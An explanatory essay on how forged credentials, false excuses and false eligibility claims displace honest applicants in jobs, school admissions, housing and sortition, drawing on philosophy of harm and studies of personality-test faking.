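# How fabricated credentials displace honest applicants in competitive selection

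## Competitive selection and the kinds of false claim

Competitive selection means awarding something scarce, such as a job, a university seat or a flat, to only some of the people who apply. Some applicants lie or forge documents to be selected. Because the number of winners is limited, a successful lie can leave an honest applicant with nothing.

In an invented example, a veterinary practice in Hull has one receptionist's job to fill. Colin Marsh applies with a glowing reference that he wrote himself in the name of a clinic where he never worked. Ruth Adeyemi applies with two genuine references that are decent but not glowing. The practice manager hires Colin, though she would have hired Ruth without the forged reference. She writes to thank Ruth for applying but gives no reason for the rejection, and she couldn't give the true one because she doesn't know that Colin's reference was forged.

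The manager here is the *selector*, the person or body that decides who gets a place, such as an employer, a university, a funder or a landlord. A *place* is anything the selector awards in limited number, such as a job, an admission, a scholarship, a grant or a tenancy. Colin is a *fabricator*, an applicant who knowingly gives the selector a false claim or document in order to win a place. Someone who honestly misremembers a grade is not a fabricator. Ruth is the *marginal applicant*, the best-ranked applicant left without a place and so the next in line for one. Her loss is *displacement*, which means an honest applicant's loss of a place, or of a chance of one, that he or she would have had without the false claim. The definition includes lost chances because some selection rules spread the harm of a lie, slightly lowering everyone else's chance instead of taking a whole place from one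 person.

### Five ways of giving out places

Selectors mostly rank applicants, run a queue, set a pass mark, hold a draw or use their discretion, and many combine these methods. England's *School Admissions Code* (2021), which sets binding rules for state-funded schools, includes examples of several. It was still the current version in 2026, though the law firm Ward Hadaway expected a revised one later that year (*School admissions code briefing note*, 2026).

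Ranking is the simplest method to analyse. The selector ranks the applicants by score and admits them from the top until the places are filled. The cutoff is the lowest score admitted. Suppose a college has three places, and four honest applicants score 90, 84, 79 and 75. A fifth applicant, whose true score is 60, submits a forged 88. The cutoff rises from 79 to 84, and the applicant with 79 is rejected. The applicant with 75 would have been rejected anyway.

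Economists have a fairness test for rankings called *no justified envy*, which requires that nobody miss a place that went to someone who ranks lower for it. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), a framework for economists who want to influence policy, reports that an allocation passes this test if and only if some set of cutoffs supports it. The test cannot detect a forged score when it is applied to the submitted scores. The college's allocation passes on those scores, even though the applicant with 79 missed a place that went to someone whose true score is 60, and she has no way of finding out.

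*Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2021) proves that when all applicants can work to raise their scores, and the same effort has the same cost for each of them, everyone's chance of admission is unchanged in equilibrium. The proof depends on that shared cost, but the cost of lying differs between applicants. *Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024) models the applicant's payoff as the value of the outcome minus the cost of falsifying the score. This cost is zero for a true score. For a false one, it depends on the applicant's true score and on personal traits, including skill at gaming the system and discomfort with lying. An applicant who can't bring herself to forge credentials therefore stays at her true score while less scrupulous rivals move ahead of her.

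In a queue, the selector serves people in order of arrival. American public housing works roughly like this, according to working-group notes from the research network EAAMO. Households with incomes below 80% of the area median qualify, and the authority houses them first come, first served, at times giving priority for location, veteran status or an emergency such as domestic abuse. A household that earns too much can join the queue by understating its income, and a household can move up the queue by inventing an emergency. Everyone it gets ahead of waits one turn longer, which can be a long time where flats rarely become vacant.

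People also game queues without lying. Alvin Roth (1993), reviewing Jon Elster's *Local Justice*, a book on how institutions share out scarce goods, mentions doctors who put fetuses on the organ transplant list so that the children would already have waiting time at birth. Organs went to different patients than the rule's designers intended, and the rules had to change.

English schools' waiting lists are rankings. The *School Admissions Code* forbids schools from giving priority by date of application and requires them to rank the list again each time a child is added. So a false claim that arrives months late can still push down a child who has been on the list since spring.

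When selection combines a pass mark with limited places, an applicant can cheat at two stages. English grammar schools, which select by academic ability, must tell parents the test results and make clear that these don't guarantee a place. Some schools then admit the highest scorers among the children who passed. Others choose among them by different criteria, with priority for children in care. At these schools, a parent could fake the pass or, if the child passed honestly, fake whatever the school uses to choose among those who passed, such as a home address. Grammar schools also needn't fill every place if too few children reach the standard, so a faked pass may sometimes take a place that would otherwise have stayed empty.

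In a random draw among eligible applicants, a false claim can get an ineligible person into the draw but can't improve their odds once they are in it. With ten places and 40 honest entrants, each has a 25% chance. Adding one ineligible entrant lowers that to about 24.4%. If the ineligible entrant wins, one honest entrant misses out, and no one can tell which. The waiting list doesn't identify that person either, because the Code requires a fresh draw each time a randomly allocated place comes up from the list. But every honest entrant has certainly suffered the *loss of a chance*, a reduction in the probability of winning that is treated as a harm in its own right.

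Employers usually hire at their discretion, drawing up a shortlist and choosing from it. A false claim can get the fabricator onto the list and then influence the final choice. According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *R v Andrewes* (2022), Jon Andrewes became chief executive of St Margaret's Hospice in Taunton after claiming university degrees and relevant experience that he did not have. The court noted that the application pack had listed a first degree as "essential" and an MBA as "desirable". On those terms, an honest application without a degree should have failed at the first sift. It is harder to say who would have got the job instead, because a panel that uses its judgement has no cutoff to check.

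A false claim may also make no difference. In June 2026 a Nairobi court convicted a former revenue collection assistant at the city's water company who had used a forged commerce degree to get his job. The magistrate remarked that the post had not required a degree (The Standard, *Ex-Nairobi Water employee to pay Sh4.8m fine or serve 36-month jail term*, 2026). He may still have displaced someone, because a degree that the employer didn't ask for can tip a close decision, just as a "desirable" MBA can.

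### Credentials, excuses and eligibility

A *fabricated credential* is a false claim or document about a qualification, job, result, reference or income. Colin's reference is one example, and some fabricated credentials are sold. In March 2026 York Crown Court jailed David Grundy for three years for running an online business that sold forged certificates from universities and awarding bodies, some for more than £1,000 each. Harrogate Informer's *Forger who made £900k selling fake qualifications is investigated and sentenced* (2026) reports that he had thousands of customers, and that investigators identified at least 70 of them in the UK. Some used the certificates to get onto higher education courses, and others used them to get jobs in fields including optometry, electrical installation and law.

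A *fabricated excuse* is a false account of illness, bereavement or hardship, used to gain time, leniency or priority. It needn't have anything to do with merit. A scholarship applicant who invents a funeral to get another week for her essay hasn't lied about her ability, but she has gained time that her rivals didn't have. A false excuse can also gain an applicant formal priority. The *School Admissions Code* lets schools give priority for social or medical need on evidence such as a doctor's letter, which a parent could forge.

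A *false eligibility claim* is a false claim to belong to the group for which the selector reserves a place. The familiar example is a parent who gives a false address to get a child into a school that favours local families. Bristol City Council's *When we can withdraw a school place offer* lists a false address among the grounds for withdrawal. The Chief Schools Adjudicator estimated that parents made 4,200 fraudulent applications for school places in England in 2009, a figure that William Hunter cites in *Local Government Lawyer*. The estimate is old and doesn't measure how many children lost a place. Perez-Richet and Skreta cite more recent evidence of fake addresses in Denmark but call it only suggestive.

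The categories overlap in borderline cases. A forger may use the same payslip template to overstate a tenant's income to a private landlord, which is a fabricated credential, or to understate it to a public housing authority, which supports a false eligibility claim.

### When nobody loses a place

Many liars gain something without taking it from another applicant. Roth reports Elster's distinction between selection, where an institution ranks people and gives a scarce good to those at the top, and admission, where it compares each person with a threshold and gives the good to everyone who passes. The right to vote, driving licences and pass-fail courses with no limit on passes all work by admission. A learner who cheats in a driving test may endanger other road users, but he doesn't deprive another learner of a licence.

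Liu and colleagues make much the same distinction in computer science, between classification, which judges each entry on its own, and ranking, where the result depends on the other entries. One of their examples of ranking is admission to Berkeley, which they say accepts about 15% of its applicants. Even if every applicant got much better, Berkeley would not admit correspondingly more of them. The *selection ratio* is the number of places divided by the number of applicants, which is about 0.15 at Berkeley and 0.02 for a single job with 50 applicants.

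A false claim usually displaces no one when there are at least as many places as applicants. Under the *School Admissions Code*, any school except a grammar school must offer every applicant a place if it has room for them all. A parent who gives a false address to a half-empty primary school therefore gains nothing by it, and no other child is worse off.

A fabricated credential can displace honest applicants even when there is no limit on how many people can hold the real one. There is no quota on qualified electricians, so having a forged electrician's certificate does not by itself displace anyone. But a particular vacancy has room for only one person, so the certificate's owner displaces someone when he uses it to get the job ahead of an honest candidate.

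The number of places isn't always fixed either. A university that has admitted a fabricator may also admit the applicant who just missed, and then nobody has lost a place. English schools may admit more pupils than their published number. The normal limit for an infant class is 30 pupils to one teacher, but the Code allows extra children in limited cases, such as when a family wins an appeal. The other pupils must still share their teacher with one more child.

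The number of available places can also shrink. Dyson (2026), in *Warning over last-minute bids to cut primary intakes*, reports that in November 2026 the admissions watchdog warned councils it might reject late requests to cut primary school intakes if the cuts would leave children without a place. If such a cut goes through, a false address can deprive another child of a place, though it would have harmed no one at a school with places to spare.

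After Grundy's sentencing, the chairman of National Trading Standards spoke of risk to the public, defrauded employers and the time awarding bodies waste on forgeries, Harrogate Informer reported. A spokesperson for the bodies added that fake certificates undermine the work of honest students. Neither mentioned the people who had applied for the same jobs and come second. The two officials mostly described *dispersed harm*, which is made up of small losses to many people. In the Hull case, it would fall on the clients, who get a worse receptionist, and on later applicants, whose genuine references the manager trusts a little less. Ruth's lost job is a *concentrated harm*, a large loss that falls on one person or a few.

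## Which applicant loses the place

A lie displaces the honest applicants who have no place but would have had one if the fabricator had applied truthfully. In Hull, Colin's lie displaced Ruth in this way.

This applies what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account of harm, which holds that an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had the event not occurred. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) state the account in *Plural harm* and then argue against it, and some of their objections matter for selection.

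### Telling the truth and never applying

Suppose that 100 people apply for 10 places and the selector ranks them by score. One applicant should rank 40th, but a forged exam result puts him 5th. The top four stay where they are. The applicants who should have ranked 5th to 9th, including the one now directly below him, each drop one position but still get in. The applicant who should have ranked 10th drops to 11th and loses her place. Those who should have ranked 11th to 39th also drop one position, but they would not have got in anyway.

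If the fabricator's true rank is 8th and the forgery lifts him to 3rd, he displaces nobody from the ten places, because he would have got in honestly. He does displace someone if rank within the ten matters. For example, if the top three also receive a bursary, he takes one from the applicant whose true rank is 3rd.

One could instead compare the actual result with the result if the fabricator had never applied. For the man with a true rank of 40th, the answer is the same, because an honest application from him would have won nothing. But on this comparison, the man with a true rank of 8th displaced the true 11th, who would have had the last place without him. She would also have missed out if he had applied honestly, because he was the better candidate. Comparing the lie with an honest application separates the effect of lying from the effect of ordinary competition for scarce places.

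The applicant whose true rank was 11th may still complain that the selector failed to enforce its rule against lying. Some selectors, including Bristol City Council, can withdraw a place when they discover a lie. If the selector here had caught and disqualified the man whose true rank was 8th, she would have got in. But his lie did not take a place from her, because she would not have had one if he had told the truth.

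The comparison must also be with an honest application, not with whatever the fabricator would otherwise have done. Carlson and colleagues discuss a case in which Bobby Knight, who is in anger management, chokes a philosopher he would have dismembered without his new techniques. Read literally, the counterfactual account implies that the choking did no harm, because the alternative was worse. A fabricator could similarly argue that if he hadn't bought a forged degree, he would have forged a reference, which would have worked just as well. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, traces such problems to the counterfactual account's use of one criterion for every act, and proposes a revision that emphasizes the relevant alternatives. In a selection contest, the relevant alternative is surely an honest application, since that is what the selector asked for.

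### Three lies and three losers

Suppose three applicants with true ranks of 40th, 55th and 70th compete for ten places, and each forges a score good enough for the top ten. That leaves seven places for honest applicants, so those truly ranked 8th, 9th and 10th miss out on places they would have won if the fabricators had told the truth.

Correcting only Doyle's score reopens one place, which goes to the true 8th, the best-ranked applicant without a place. Correcting only Ellis's score, or only Frost's, has the same result. Asking separately whom each lie harmed therefore identifies the same woman three times, and never the true 9th or the true 10th. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) lists among the objections to the account that it finds many harms where there is just one. The true 8th's case fits this objection well, because each of the three lies, considered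 separately, deprived her of a place, but she lost only one.

| Who missed out | What is enough to keep her out | What would let her in |
|---|---|---|
| True 8th | All three lies | Honesty from any one fabricator |
| True 9th | Any two lies | Honesty from any two fabricators |
| True 10th | Any one lie | Honesty from all three fabricators |

Carlson and colleagues use killings with the same structure. In one case, two people inject a man with substances that are harmless separately but lethal when mixed. His death depends on both injections, as the true 8th's loss depends on all three lies. In another, three people shoot a man and any two of the shots would have killed him, which matches the true 9th's situation. The true 10th's situation is like one in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*,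 meaning that more than enough happened to produce the result.

The applicant who truly ranked 10th is the hardest to account for. Doyle can tell her that she would have lost anyway, because of Ellis and Frost. Ellis and Frost can each say the same about the other two. If all three excuses are valid, nobody's lie caused her to lose the place, even though she would have it if nobody had lied.

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed this kind of excuse in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One of the mistakes is to suppose that, if effects make an act right or wrong, only the effects of that single act count. Parfit accepted that neither of two simultaneous killers harms the victim, in the sense of leaving him worse off than he would otherwise have been. But he argued that an act which harms no one can still be wrong because it belongs to a set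 of acts that together harm someone. The group responsible is the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. For the true 10th, that group is Doyle, Ellis and Frost. A fourth liar whose forged score still left him 90th would not belong to it.

The smallest-group rule has trouble with the true 9th applicant. She would have got in if any two of Doyle, Ellis and Frost had been honest, so there are three smallest groups. Parfit met the same difficulty in a rescue case where five people stand on a platform and the weight of any four would have saved a hundred miners. He conceded that his rule needed a further claim.

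On another philosopher Neil Feit's account, as Carlson and colleagues present it, a set of acts harms someone if it is one of these minimal harmful sets or a combination of several. This implies that the three lies together harmed the true 8th, 9th and 10th, which is the answer most people would want. Carlson and colleagues reject the account because of cases like that of a man who takes two painkillers when one would have cured his headache without giving him heartburn. Each pill makes him worse off, given the other, but he is still better off than if he had taken neither. Feit's account then implies that the pills both harm and benefit him overall, which is a contradiction.

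That objection does not apply to the ranking example. If a fabricator whose true record falls below the line tells the truth, honest applicants can only move up or keep their rank. No collection of such lies can leave a displaced applicant better off, so the contradiction cannot arise. Feit's account may well fail in general but still give the right answer for a simple ranking.

Parfit (1988) later changed his mind about part of the argument, writing in a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, that the mistake had been his own and that there is never any need to appeal to what people do together. He now distinguished what is wrong given all the facts from what is wrong given what the agent had reason to believe. Given all the facts, two simultaneous killers act wrongly together, but neither does so individually. Blame, however, attaches to individuals and, in his view, depends on what each intended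 and tried to do. If neither killer knew about the other, both attempted murder, and it would not be unjust to punish each of them as a murderer.

The later view is simpler when applied to the three fabricators. None of them knew about the others, and each expected to take a place from whoever would otherwise have had it. They also have a weaker claim than Parfit's killers to have made no difference, because each lie, given the other two, did take a place from an honest applicant, although in Doyle's case that applicant wasn't the true 10th.

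Sharing the losses equally, so that each fabricator displaced a third of each loser, gives the right total of one place per fabricator, but it doesn't predict what honesty would have changed. If Doyle alone had been honest, the true 8th would have gained a place and the other two losers would still have had none. Parfit showed the same flaw with another example about a mine. Four people can save a hundred miners, and a fifth could either join them or go and save ten people elsewhere. Dividing the hundred lives equally among five rescuers credits him with twenty for joining, more than the ten he would save by going. But the four can save all the miners without him, so if he joins them, ten people die whom he could have saved.

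In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004) measure responsibility by degree rather than as a share. They find the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. If that number is N, the degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1). When a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other votes must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. Doyle's degree of responsibility is 1 for the true 8th's loss, which already depends on him. It is 1/2 for the true 9th's, because one other fabricator would have to be honest first, and 1/3 for the true 10th's.

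The sums of these figures have no meaning. The three fabricators' responsibility totals 3 for the true 8th's loss and 1½ for the true 9th's. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the measure does not behave like a probability, although it runs from 0 to 1. Chockler and Halpern also say it doesn't settle moral responsibility, because it leaves out the agent's intentions and alternatives.

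Their separate measure of blame is closer to Parfit's later view. It is roughly the degree of responsibility the agent should expect, given what he knows. Suppose Doyle thinks it 90% likely that he is the only liar and 10% likely that there are two others like him. His degree of blame for the true 10th's loss is then 0.9 × 1 plus 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.93. Discovering that Ellis and Frost had also lied would barely help him.

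When several applicants lie, "Whom did this lie harm?" therefore combines two questions with different answers. The first is who lost a place through lying. If all the fabricators had made true claims, the true 8th, 9th and 10th would have got in, so all three lost places. The second is who would have gained a place if only one fabricator had been honest, and the answer is the true 8th. A selector who catches only Doyle and reopens one place should offer it to the true 8th, but that doesn't mean the other two lost fairly.

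### When nobody can say who would have won

Even where no list identifies the loser, it is possible to work out how much chance the other applicants lost between them.

Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, study sortition, the random selection of members for bodies such as citizens' assemblies. They note that the applicants' chances of selection always add up to the number of seats. The same is true of any contest that fills all its places. A selector who filled ten places in each of a thousand contests would hand out ten thousand places, so the applicants' chances in each contest must add up to ten, however they are divided.

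A lie changes the individual chances but not their total, provided that the selector would fill every place either way. So whatever the fabricator gains, the others must lose:

fabricator's chance with the lie − his chance if honest = others' total chance if he is honest − their total chance with the lie

An employer shortlists five equally strong finalists for a job, one of whom got there with a forged degree. Each has a 1/5 chance. Suppose first that, if he had been honest, the employer would have shortlisted an equally strong sixth applicant in his place. The four honest finalists would still have had a 1/5 chance each, so they lost nothing. The only person his lie affected may be the sixth applicant, who never got an interview and lost the 1/5 chance that he gained.

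Suppose instead that the employer would have interviewed only four people. Each would have had a 1/4 chance, but the forged degree cut it to 1/5. Each lost 1/20, and their combined loss is again 1/5.

Those are the losses before the employer decides. If an honest finalist then wins, she would presumably have won without the fabricator too, so his lie did not change the result. If the fabricator wins, one of the four honest finalists has lost the job, and each had a 1/4 chance of being that person. He wins one time in five, so each honest finalist's chance of losing the job to him is 1/5 of 1/4, or 1/20, which matches the loss calculated before the decision.

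The choice of baseline matters more here than in a ranking, because even a weak honest applicant usually has some chance. If a candidate would have an 8% chance with his real references and has a 20% chance with forged ones, the forgery lowers his rivals' combined chances by 12 percentage points. Comparing with a contest he never entered would put their loss at 20 points, which wrongly includes the 8 he was entitled to compete for.

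The fabricator's gain exceeds the other applicants' total loss when the selector might otherwise have left the place empty. For example, if a funder gives its only fellowship to a fabricator but would have kept it for next year had it known the truth, none of this year's other applicants has lost the fellowship. In general, the fabricator's gain equals the others' total loss plus any increase in the average number of places filled.

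"Total loss" in the equation means net loss, since a lie can help some honest applicants while it hurts others. Suppose a panel has one seat for someone under 30 and one for someone older, and each is filled by lottery. Two younger and four older people volunteer, so the younger ones have a 1/2 chance each and the older ones 1/4. Then one of the older volunteers claims to be 29, which leaves three contenders for each seat and gives everyone a 1/3 chance. The liar gains 1/12, while the two younger volunteers lose 1/6 each, a total of 1/3, or four times his gain. The other 1/4 goes to the three honest older volunteers, who gain 1/12 each because they have one fewer rival. So when the selector would fill every place with or without the lie, the losers together lose at least as much as the fabricator gains, and possibly much more.

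Baharav and Flanigan measure manipulation in three ways that correspond to these figures: the most a group of liars can raise one member's chance of selection, the most they can lower an outsider's, and the number of seats they can expect to shift from one part of the population to another. In each case they compare the result with what would happen if the same volunteers all reported truthfully, not if the liars had never volunteered.

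How much a liar can gain depends on the design of the lottery. The well-known method Leximin raises the lowest chances of selection as far as the quotas allow. Baharav and Flanigan explain that someone who guesses which scarce group is needed to fill the quotas can falsely claim to belong to it, and Leximin may raise his chance to certainty. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) reports that as the pool grows, liars can raise their probability of selection under Leximin by almost 1. One false answer on a form can therefore take almost a whole seat from the other volunteers between them. An alternative that keeps the highest chances down resists lying much better, but it often gives many volunteers no chance at all.

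### Rivals who lie and losses that move on

The person next in line may also be lying. In this version of the ranking of 100 applicants, Doyle's forged score still puts him 5th and Frost is honest, but Ellis has forged a score that puts him 11th, just above the true 10th. If only Doyle had been honest, Ellis would have taken the last place. If only Ellis had been honest, Doyle would still have kept the true 10th out. The true 10th would have got in only if both men had told the truth.

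Parfit's group rule makes Doyle and Ellis jointly responsible. He used it for a case in which one man poisons a victim and another kills him painlessly before the poison can work. Carlson and colleagues object that such rules can include people who did nothing to bring about the harm. In their example, a man shoots a victim dead, and a second man, who would have killed the victim if the first hadn't, then fires into the body.

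Ellis is rather like the second gunman, since he tried to take a place and got nothing. It seems more accurate to say that Doyle took the true 10th's place and Ellis is keeping her from getting it back. If the selector later exposes Doyle and offers his place to the next person on the list, Ellis will receive it and will then be displacing her in the ordinary way.

Grants complicate the count of displaced applicants because they vary in size. A fabricated application that wins £60,000 may take money that would have funded three honest projects at £20,000 each.

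In the reverse case, suppose three fabricated applications win £20,000 each, and the only honest project still waiting needs £60,000 to start. Exposing one fabricator would free only £20,000, which the funder would keep. Each fabricator can therefore truthfully say that his own honesty would have changed nothing for anyone else. This is a true case of overdetermination, like the two simultaneous shots, which the ranking example was not quite. Parfit's later view still allows blame, provided each fabricator had reason to think the money would otherwise go to an honest applicant.

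Applicants who lose a place often recover. Suppose Ruth finds an equally good job in Beverley a month after the Hull practice turns her down. On Parfit's 1984 account, the harm an act does to someone includes all the benefits and losses that follow from it, however remotely. Her overall loss is then a month's pay and the trouble of applying again. If the Beverley job were better than the Hull one, she might even have gained overall. She would still have been displaced, because she lost a place she would otherwise have had. Her later luck doesn't determine whether Colin also wronged her.

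She may also recover by taking a job that would otherwise have gone to someone else. Suppose three clinics hire a receptionist one after another: Hull at £29,000 a year, Beverley at £27,000 and Goole at £25,000. Ruth is the strongest candidate, followed by Sam, Priya and Colin, and everyone takes the best-paid job they can get. If Colin is honest, Ruth goes to Hull, Sam to Beverley and Priya to Goole, and Colin is out of work. If he forges his reference, he goes to Hull, Ruth to Beverley and Sam to Goole, and Priya is out of work.

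Ruth and Sam have each lost £2,000 a year, and Priya has lost £25,000. Ruth, who was next in line for Colin's job, has lost much less than Priya, who may never have applied to Hull. Ruth beat Sam fairly, and Sam beat Priya fairly, but Colin's lie is still a remote cause of Sam's and Priya's losses, and Parfit's account includes remote causes.

The three losses add up to £29,000, the same amount Colin gained. Adding up the full salaries of the lost jobs gives £81,000, which overstates the loss because it doesn't subtract the salaries of the jobs Ruth and Sam got instead. Counting only Ruth's lost salary gives the right total but assigns nearly all of it to the wrong person.

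Real chains are much harder to trace, because each contest adds another guess about who would have won. They can also stop early. If a fourth clinic had been short of applicants and offered £24,000, Priya could have gone there without displacing anyone, and her loss would have been £1,000. Colin could also have had that job if he had been honest, so his gain from the lie would have fallen to £5,000, which again equals the combined losses of the other three.

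## How often faking changes who is selected

Personnel psychologists have come closest to counting how many places liars take from other applicants, but they have mostly studied personality questionnaires, not forged documents. The employer asks applicants how much they agree with statements such as "I am a productive person", scores their answers and hires the top scorers. In this field, *faking* means deliberately giving untrue answers about oneself to raise a selection score. A *hiring discrepancy* occurs when an employer hires a faker it would have rejected on an honest score.

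Questionnaires suit this research because psychologists can ask the same people to answer again with nothing at stake. They can use the second set of answers as a substitute for an honest application and compare who would be selected under each set. The Hull vacancy doesn't allow this comparison because nobody can rerun it with Colin's real references.

The mechanism also applies to forged credentials, since in both cases a false claim moves one person up a ranking and others down, but the percentages don't carry over. Claiming to be tidy costs nothing, and an employer can hardly disprove it. A forged certificate costs money, the awarding body can expose it, and its owner can end up in court, so presumably fewer applicants take the risk. But a forged degree can also get someone past a requirement they don't meet, whereas faking a questionnaire usually just adds some points.

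### Why fakers collect at the top

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a large firm and their honest scores follow a bell curve. One in ten applicants fakes, which raises their score by one standard deviation, enough to lift an average applicant above about 84% of the honest ones. The fakers are otherwise no better or worse, so they would win a tenth of the places if everyone were judged on honest scores. The table gives the average results for three different numbers of places.

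| Places | Places fakers win | Places they would win honestly | Honest applicants displaced | Share of honest would-be winners displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82 | 50 | 32 | 7% |
| 100 | 33 | 10 | 23 | 25% |
| 10 | 5.6 | 1 | 4.6 | 51% |

When scores follow a bell curve, few honest applicants score very high, so fakers who all move up by the same amount can soon outnumber them at the top. The most selective contest displaces the fewest people because it has the fewest places. But an honest applicant who would win one of its ten places if nobody faked has only about an even chance of getting it.

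*The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions* (Rosse, Stecher and colleagues, 1998) documents this crowding among real applicants to a property management firm at a Colorado ski resort. The firm was hiring housekeepers, laundry attendants, maintenance workers and front desk clerks, mostly for the season. The researchers gave a personality questionnaire to 197 applicants and 73 employees in the same jobs, and promised the employees that management wouldn't see their individual answers. The applicants scored more than one standard deviation higher than the employees on a set of items meant to detect deliberate distortion.

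The researchers called distortion extreme when an applicant scored at least three standard deviations above the employees' average. Of the 162 applicants with complete answers, 21 (13%) did. The researchers then ranked all 162 by conscientiousness, the trait most consistently related to job performance. Extreme distorters took seven of the top eight ranks, where an even spread would have given them one. They took nine of the top 16, 14 of the top 32 and 19 of the top 81.

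The firm didn't hire from this list. It also used an ability test and an interview, so the seven names can't be counted as seven hires. The items that measure distortion are also imperfect, because an unusually scrupulous person may truthfully give the flattering answers. Even among the employees, who had little reason to lie, distortion scores correlated at about 0.4 with scores for dutifulness and deliberation. Some of the seven may have been conscientious people who described themselves accurately.

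Rosse and colleagues also subtracted each applicant's distortion score from their conscientiousness score and ranked everyone again. Three of the original top eight dropped out, all of them extreme distorters. The applicant who now ranked first had originally been 14th and had a below-average distortion score. If the firm had filled eight jobs from the original list, it would have rejected that applicant. Subtracting one questionnaire score from another doesn't recover an honest score, so the new ranking can't establish who would have been selected if everyone had answered honestly.

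### When honest scores are available

Peterson, Griffith and Converse (2009), in *Examining the Role of Applicant Faking in Hiring Decisions*, compared the scores people got as job applicants with the scores the same people got when asked to answer honestly. The experimenters visited psychology classes at an American university, posing as consultants, and gave 370 students the chance to apply for a customer service job. The students took a test of general mental ability and filled in a conscientiousness questionnaire scored from 12 to 60. The experimenters then admitted that there was no job and asked them to answer the questionnaire again, honestly. A subgroup of 132 had already given honest answers a month earlier. The study counted students as fakers if their applicant score was more than 8.23 points above their honest score, and 72 students (19.5%) met that threshold.

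If the fictional firm had hired the 37 students with the highest conscientiousness scores (a selection ratio of 10%), it would have hired 15 fakers (40.5%), none of whom would have got in on an honest score. With 74 places, it would have hired 21 fakers, and again none would have got in on an honest score. With 111 places, it would have hired 33 fakers, of whom only one would have got in on an honest score.

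Few employers hire on one questionnaire, so the researchers also tried four ways of combining it with the ability test. These are the results for 37 places:

| Method of selection | Fakers hired | Hiring discrepancies |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness alone | 15 | 15 |
| Both scores, weighted equally | 10 | 8 |
| Both scores, weighted by regression | 11 | 7 |
| Pass mark on conscientiousness, then ranking by ability | 10 | 8 |
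| Pass mark on ability, then ranking by conscientiousness | 11 | 11 |

Regression weights reflect how well each test predicts job performance. Here they came from earlier research and gave ability nearly twice the weight of conscientiousness. Peterson and colleagues report that this method reduced discrepancies from 100% to 63.6% of the fakers hired. The number of places affected fell more sharply, from 15 to 7, because fewer fakers were hired. With 74 places, discrepancies fell from 21 to 9, and with 111 places, from 32 to 14. Faking was almost unrelated to ability, so students who inflated their conscientiousness score still had to earn their ability score. An ability pass mark helped less, since ranking among those who passed still depended on the questionnaire. These counts are small, and the fall from 15 fakers to 10 or 11 could have been due to chance.

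The result that all 15 fakers would have lost out is also less striking than it looks. The top mark was 60 and scores were whole numbers, so nobody who counted as a faker can have had an honest score above 51. If honest scores followed a bell curve with the reported average and spread, the top 10% would have started at about 54, so the fakers were almost bound to miss it.

Another difficulty is regression to the mean. People chosen for an exceptionally high score tend to score closer to average the next time, because the first score was partly luck. Some students' scores changed greatly between the two questionnaires. One scored 38 points lower as an applicant than when answering honestly, more likely through carelessness than in an attempt to get the job. Carelessness can presumably raise a score as well, and the researchers' rule would then count an honest student as a faker.

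Across all 370 students, the two scores correlated at only 0.42. When two bell-shaped sets of scores correlate at that level, about ten of the top 37 people in one will also be in the top 37 in the other, whatever the reason the scores differ. The discrepancy count therefore probably includes some people who were lucky rather than dishonest. It also leaves out anyone who gained a place by adding eight points or fewer.

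Some students still faked their answers. The average score was about three points higher when the students thought a job was at stake, more than chance would explain. Fakers made up similar proportions of the students who had answered honestly a month earlier (17.3%) and of the others (20.6%), so the order of the two questionnaires doesn't seem to have produced the result.

The 15 discrepancies are places that fakers won but would not have won honestly. Correcting only those 15 scores might not give every one of those places to an honest student, because another 57 students had faked and missed the top 37. Some of them may have been next in line, as Ellis was when he forged his way to 11th in a contest for ten places.

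Real applicants show the same pattern. In *Do applicants fake?*, Griffith, Chmielowski and Yoshita (2007) contacted people who had applied for a job and asked them to repeat the personality questionnaire honestly. Between 30% and 50% had raised their scores when applying, depending on how much the researchers allowed for measurement error. Applicants' ranks changed enough between the two questionnaires to affect hiring decisions.

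### Why the employer may hardly notice

Psychologists often judge a selection test by its validity, the correlation between people's scores and their later job performance. In the 1990s the prevailing view was that faking left validity intact. Rosse and colleagues explained that faking could still change who got the jobs, because employers hire from the top of the ranking, and the correlation across the whole pool barely changes when a few people there swap places.

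Newer evidence suggests that faking does lower validity. In *Evaluating the impact of faking on the criterion-related validity of personality assessments*, Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2025) pooled 80 pairs of samples, each with one group of honest respondents and one with a motive to fake. The motivated groups were real applicants in 25 pairs and people told to fake in the other 55. Their validity was 64% to 72% of that in the honest groups, depending on the trait, but the tests generally remained useful. Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings*, also found consistently lower validity when more was at stake.

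Even when faking lowers a test's validity, an employer may gain little by catching fakers. In *The impact of corrections for faking on the validity of noncognitive measures in selection settings*, Schmitt and Oswald (2006) simulated hiring under 2,304 combinations of conditions, 1,000 times each. Removing up to 30% of applicants for suspected faking and hiring the next-best applicants instead hardly changed the average job performance of those hired, even though they assumed that the employer could measure faking perfectly. Performance depended much more on how well the test predicted it and how selective the employer was.

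Suppose, for example, that a test has a validity of 0.2, one of the values in the simulation. An honest applicant who scores one standard deviation above a faker's true score should then perform, on average, only 0.2 standard deviations better in the job. If the faker displaces her from one of ten jobs, the expected average performance of the ten hires falls by 0.02 standard deviations. She loses the job, but the drop in average performance is too small for a manager to notice.

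Schmitt and Oswald accepted this point. Their conclusion was about average performance, and they said that correcting for faking could still make a significant difference to individual applicants. The employer's loss may therefore be a very poor guide to an honest applicant's loss. An employer that weighs only the cost of detecting fakers against the improvement in its workforce may reasonably decide to do nothing, because it isn't counting the job the honest applicant lost.

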